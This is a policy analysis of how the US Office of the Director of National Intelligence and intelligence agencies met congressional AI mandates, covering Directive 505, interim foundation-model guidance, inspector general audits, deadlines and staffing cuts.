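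Secrecy is harder to justify for the reports as a whole. The DNI may classify the entire annual report on adoption, and the report on novel uses would always be classified. Several other proposed reports would be unclassified, but the Senate bill would not require anyone to publish them. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress ordered the DNI to post a report on the wealth of China's leaders on a public website. It could likewise require a short public summary of how many agencies comply with the AI policies and how many have tested their systems, without naming any programs.

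## What the Director's office did in response

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was working on AI before Congress gave it any instructions on the subject. In January 2019, it published a strategy called AIM, for "augmenting intelligence using machines". The strategy put better data and computing first, then wider use of commercial AI, and left basic research for the longer term. Congress passed its first AI provisions 11 months later, and they dealt with deepfakes.

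The ethics principles of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also came before the legislation. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, from July 2020, guides staff on whether and how to develop and use AI. A companion framework covers practical decisions such as how to buy, build and manage a system. No statute then required either document. FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence* described the two as a foundation for agencies' use of AI. When Congress wrote section 6702 two years later, it told the DNI to make AI policies consistent with the principles.

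ODNI published a data strategy in July 2023 and, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, issued a directive on data management on June 7, 2024. Both help agencies adopt AI, which needs well-organized data, but they came out around the same time as the AI mandates, not in response to them.

### Writing the first AI directive

In December 2023, Congress set its deadline for six AI policies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by the following May, ODNI was drafting its first directive on AI, which would set minimum standards for all 18 agencies. In August, John Beieler, the intelligence community's AI chief under DNI Avril Haines, told the newspaper that the directive was still unfinished and would cover ethical use and the monitoring of models after deployment.

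The order in which ODNI issues policy helps explain the delay. An official in its AIM group told Vincent, a DefenseScoop reporter, that the directive had to come first and "then everything hangs off of that". Detailed standards and guidance therefore had to wait.

In the meantime, ODNI released one narrower document, interim guidance on foundation models, which are the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The guidance requires agencies to acquire models lawfully, protect information about Americans and regularly review the effects on privacy. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024) dates it to October 24, 2024, while *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) places it in November.

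Feldman called the guidance an important first step because it applied Executive Order 12333 to foundation models for the first time. The 1981 order sets basic rules for intelligence agencies, including how they collect and keep information about Americans. The rules suit databases, where an official can find a person's record and delete it. A model stores patterns from its training data, so it is unclear when an agency that acquires a model has also "collected" that data.

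### What Directive 505 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites section 6702 as part of its legal authority. Haines signed the directive on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The new administration later made technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders against diversity programs, but did not revoke the directive at that point. The amended version still requires agencies to reduce unintended bias in AI.

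The directive requires the DNI to designate a Chief AI Officer for the whole intelligence community, who chairs a council of the elements' Chief AI Officers. If the directive is still in force, a DNI who leaves the post empty violates ODNI's own rule.

Most of the other requirements fall on the elements:

- **Registration.** Each element must enter every AI model in a registry that other agencies can search, with exceptions for especially sensitive work.
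- **Risk.** Elements must assess the impact of their AI and follow minimum safeguards. They may waive a safeguard but must tell the community's Chief AI Officer within three days.
- **Audits.** Each element must audit its AI "periodically", at intervals the directive does not set.
- **Human responsibility.** Staff remain accountable for decisions they make with AI and must be able to reject its recommendations.
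- **Labels.** People who receive intelligence that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told, for example by a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

The labeling rule already goes further than a provision in the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill that would only order a study of labels for intelligence unrelated to lethal targeting. The notice of waivers is also useful, but it goes to ODNI, not Congress.

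Another rule covers models that could reveal classified data they have been exposed to. Staff must normally give such a model's output the highest classification of any of that data, though they can use a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it. A summary of a newspaper article could therefore be marked top secret because the model that produced it was trained on top-secret reports. This cautious rule could make AI much less useful for sharing intelligence with police forces or allies.

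The directive also has a large exemption. Only its risk rules apply to AI that is free to the public, unmodified and used on the same terms the public gets. An agency could argue that this includes a free model it has downloaded to a classified network. The fiscal 2026 act's rule on public models in classified environments would narrow the exemption.

### The directive and the six policies

ODNI issued the directive 26 days after the deadline for the six policies. A bigger problem is that it leaves much of what Congress wanted for later:

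- **Common vocabulary.** The directive uses the definition of AI in federal law but has no wider glossary.
- **Evaluating models.** Elements must test for unexpected changes in performance, but each chooses how often, and the directive sets no minimum score or method.
- **Tracking connected systems.** Elements must give 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously disrupt another element's work. This does not cover other systems within the same element.
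- **Suppliers' documentation.** The registry could hold this information, but the directive leaves the Chief AI Officer to decide what each entry contains.
- **Artificial training data.** The directive tells the community's Chief Data Officer to write the standards.
- **Modifying other organizations' models.** Elements may train models only on synthetic data or data they obtained and used lawfully. The interim guidance adds rules on acquiring and modifying models.

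The interim guidance, which covers one of the six subjects, is therefore the clearest public sign of work that ODNI finished before the deadline. ODNI may have issued other classified or internal policies, so the public documents do not prove that it missed the deadline for the rest. They do show that several important standards still had to be written when Haines left office, and that officials who had not planned this work became responsible for it.

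### What the inspectors general found

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published one of the audits that Congress ordered, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), on December 9, two weeks before the deadline. The auditors recommended that the department stay focused on funding for the AI requirements and also made a recommendation on AI training, according to Smith (2024), in *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence*.

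The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2024) published its audit of the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) the same month. The audit found that both were in the early stages of integrating AI, and that the FBI had published an AI policy, set up an ethics council and made an inventory of its AI uses.

FBI staff told the auditors that moving data and AI tools between classification levels was complicated and needed more money, according to FedScoop. The auditors also cited the government's "fast-changing policy landscape" as an obstacle, although FBI staff had not raised it. The auditors made three recommendations to help the FBI meet the act's requirements.

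Another obstacle was that the FBI had trouble getting detailed information from suppliers about the software in AI products, including some with built-in facial recognition, according to ID Tech Wire's *Audit Flags Transparency Issues, Bureaucratic Delays*. Congress had ordered the DNI to set minimum documentation requirements for such products. A common standard would help because a supplier can refuse one agency's request more easily than a condition that all 18 agencies impose.

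In April 2025, about four months after the deadline, the Treasury Office of Inspector General (2025) published a report that appears to answer the same mandate. But the law required a briefing to Congress, which could have taken place earlier. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Announcement of the Audit of DIA's Efforts* (2023) shows that auditors there started in September 2023. They set out to examine how far the agency's AI work was improving intelligence collection and analysis, which is a better test than counting systems.

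The Energy, Justice and Treasury reports cover four of the 18 elements, all of them in civilian departments. Their findings may not apply to the NSA or the CIA, which have far larger technical staffs and more classified data.

### Deadlines and public evidence

The table compares the main duties with the public evidence. "Not checked" means no search was made for evidence on that duty, so it does not imply a missed deadline. Even a thorough search could not settle most of these cases, because agencies can comply through classified documents or private briefings.

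| Duty | Deadline | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by each element's senior AI official | June 21, 2023 | Not checked |
| Six AI policies | December 22, 2024 | Interim guidance in autumn 2024 covers one subject; Directive 505 followed on January 17, 2025, and leaves several standards for later |
| Inspector general audits | December 23, 2024 | Energy and Justice published in December 2024, Treasury in April 2025; DIA announced an audit in 2023; audit of the DNI's coordination not checked |
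| Standards for removing DeepSeek | February 16, 2026 | Not checked |
| Strategy for intelligence on critical technologies | February 16, 2026 | Not checked |
| Adoption metrics at six agencies | September 14, 2026 | Not checked |
| List of reusable AI systems | December 18, 2026 | Not yet due |
| Last annual report on AI adoption | December 23, 2026 | Not yet due |

### More duties for a smaller office

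Congress gave ODNI more AI work while the office's leaders were shrinking it. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced that she would cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent by the end of September. She said the office had become bloated and inefficient and that the cuts would save over $700 million a year.

That saving is larger than the office's entire unclassified management account, for which Congress authorized $666.2 million in fiscal 2025 and about 2 percent more in fiscal 2026. Much of ODNI's money must therefore come from classified or other accounts, so the public figures are of little use in estimating how many people it can assign to AI.

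Congress supported a smaller office in the fiscal 2026 act. It closed ODNI's Office of Engagement and its center for counterproliferation and biosecurity, although the DNI kept the center's responsibilities. It also gave the DNI until April 17, 2026, to propose a staffing target and a plan to reach it. The act did not set the target itself, so the DNI could ask for enough people to handle the new AI duties.

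The Senate Intelligence Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would go further. Besides cutting the account and closing the Chief Data Officer's post and the Innovation Unit, it would abolish two coordinating councils and a foreign languages program, and move the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department. Congress wrote one of those councils into law as recently as the fiscal 2025 act.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill describes these changes but gives no argument for the smaller budget. Five Republican senators, including Chairman Tom Cotton, came closest to giving one in their additional views, where they wrote that parts of the intelligence community had drifted into domestic matters and should concentrate on foreign threats. This is a reason to narrow the office's mission, but it does not explain how fewer people would carry out more AI work.

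There is a reasonable case for a small office. A few experts can write rules for 18 agencies, and the agencies have their own engineers to test models. Cutting layers of management could also speed up approvals, and with them adoption.

Checking whether agencies follow the rules takes more people. Directive 505 gives the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer 24 duties, from running the model registry to setting rules for data about Americans, and the post may be vacant. The Chief Data Officer has to write the standards for documenting training data. The Senate's bill would abolish that post, so the DNI would need to reassign the work if the bill passed. Congress should at least name who will take over the work before it abolishes the post.

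### How much credit Congress deserves

Presidents and Congress were both giving orders on AI, so a document that meets a statutory duty may have been written for another reason. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI came from an executive order rather than an act of Congress. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that the memorandum fulfilled an instruction in Biden's order of October 2023.

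Directive 505 carries out both section 6702 and the memorandum. The directive's risk framework, restrictions on AI uses and impact assessments come mainly from the memorandum and a companion document. Congress's influence is clearest in the rule on training data. The version of the statute on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal law, calls for standards on "imputed, augmented, or synthetic data", and the directive uses the same phrase. It also repeats the statute's aim to "accelerate and increase" adoption.

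The timing also supports crediting Congress. ODNI was drafting the directive by May 2024, five months after Congress set its deadline and five months before Biden's memorandum. Biden's 2023 executive order could still have prompted the work. Congress probably shaped some of the directive's contents and added pressure to finish it, but ODNI might well have written a directive anyway.

For the other actions, the share of credit varies widely:

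- **Audits.** Congress deserves nearly all the credit. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General and its Justice Department counterpart both cited the fiscal 2023 law as the reason for their work.
- **The community-wide Chief AI Officer.** Congress deserves little. It required a lead official in each element, but Haines chose to appoint one for the whole community.
- **The interim guidance.** It covers a subject on Congress's list, but it mainly applies a presidential order, and it appeared at about the same time as Biden's memorandum. The public evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

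President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 had a more visible effect on individual agencies than on ODNI. It ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and work more with companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The CIA has since reorganized its technology directorate and opened a single office for dealing with companies. The NSA planned a new AI center as part of a reorganization due to finish in January 2027.

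Collins presents these changes as responses to the memorandum. Six months earlier, Congress had asked both agencies to measure how well they adopt new technology, but had not told them to reorganize. The agencies' directors also had their own reasons to move quickly, so the changes are weak evidence that the mandates worked.

In September, Trump ordered departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", a term that usually means a system more capable than any human. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still used the old term in December. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page now lists the 2020 principles, the interim guidance and a risk framework from the Biden administration under "SI" titles. The statutes still refer to AI, so anyone tracking compliance has to search for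 both terms.

In October, Trump gave the current DNI, Jay Clayton, the White House's AI portfolio. The job includes leading discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress had no part in creating the role, which comes as the Senate committee is trying to keep ODNI focused on foreign threats.

Clayton's second job could help him as DNI, because cabinet secretaries are more likely to cooperate with an official who speaks for the President on AI. It could also leave him less time for ODNI's unfinished standards. Oversight may also become harder, because presidents often resist letting White House advisers testify. The intelligence committees can question Clayton about his duties as DNI, but he may decline to discuss advice he gave the President in his other role.
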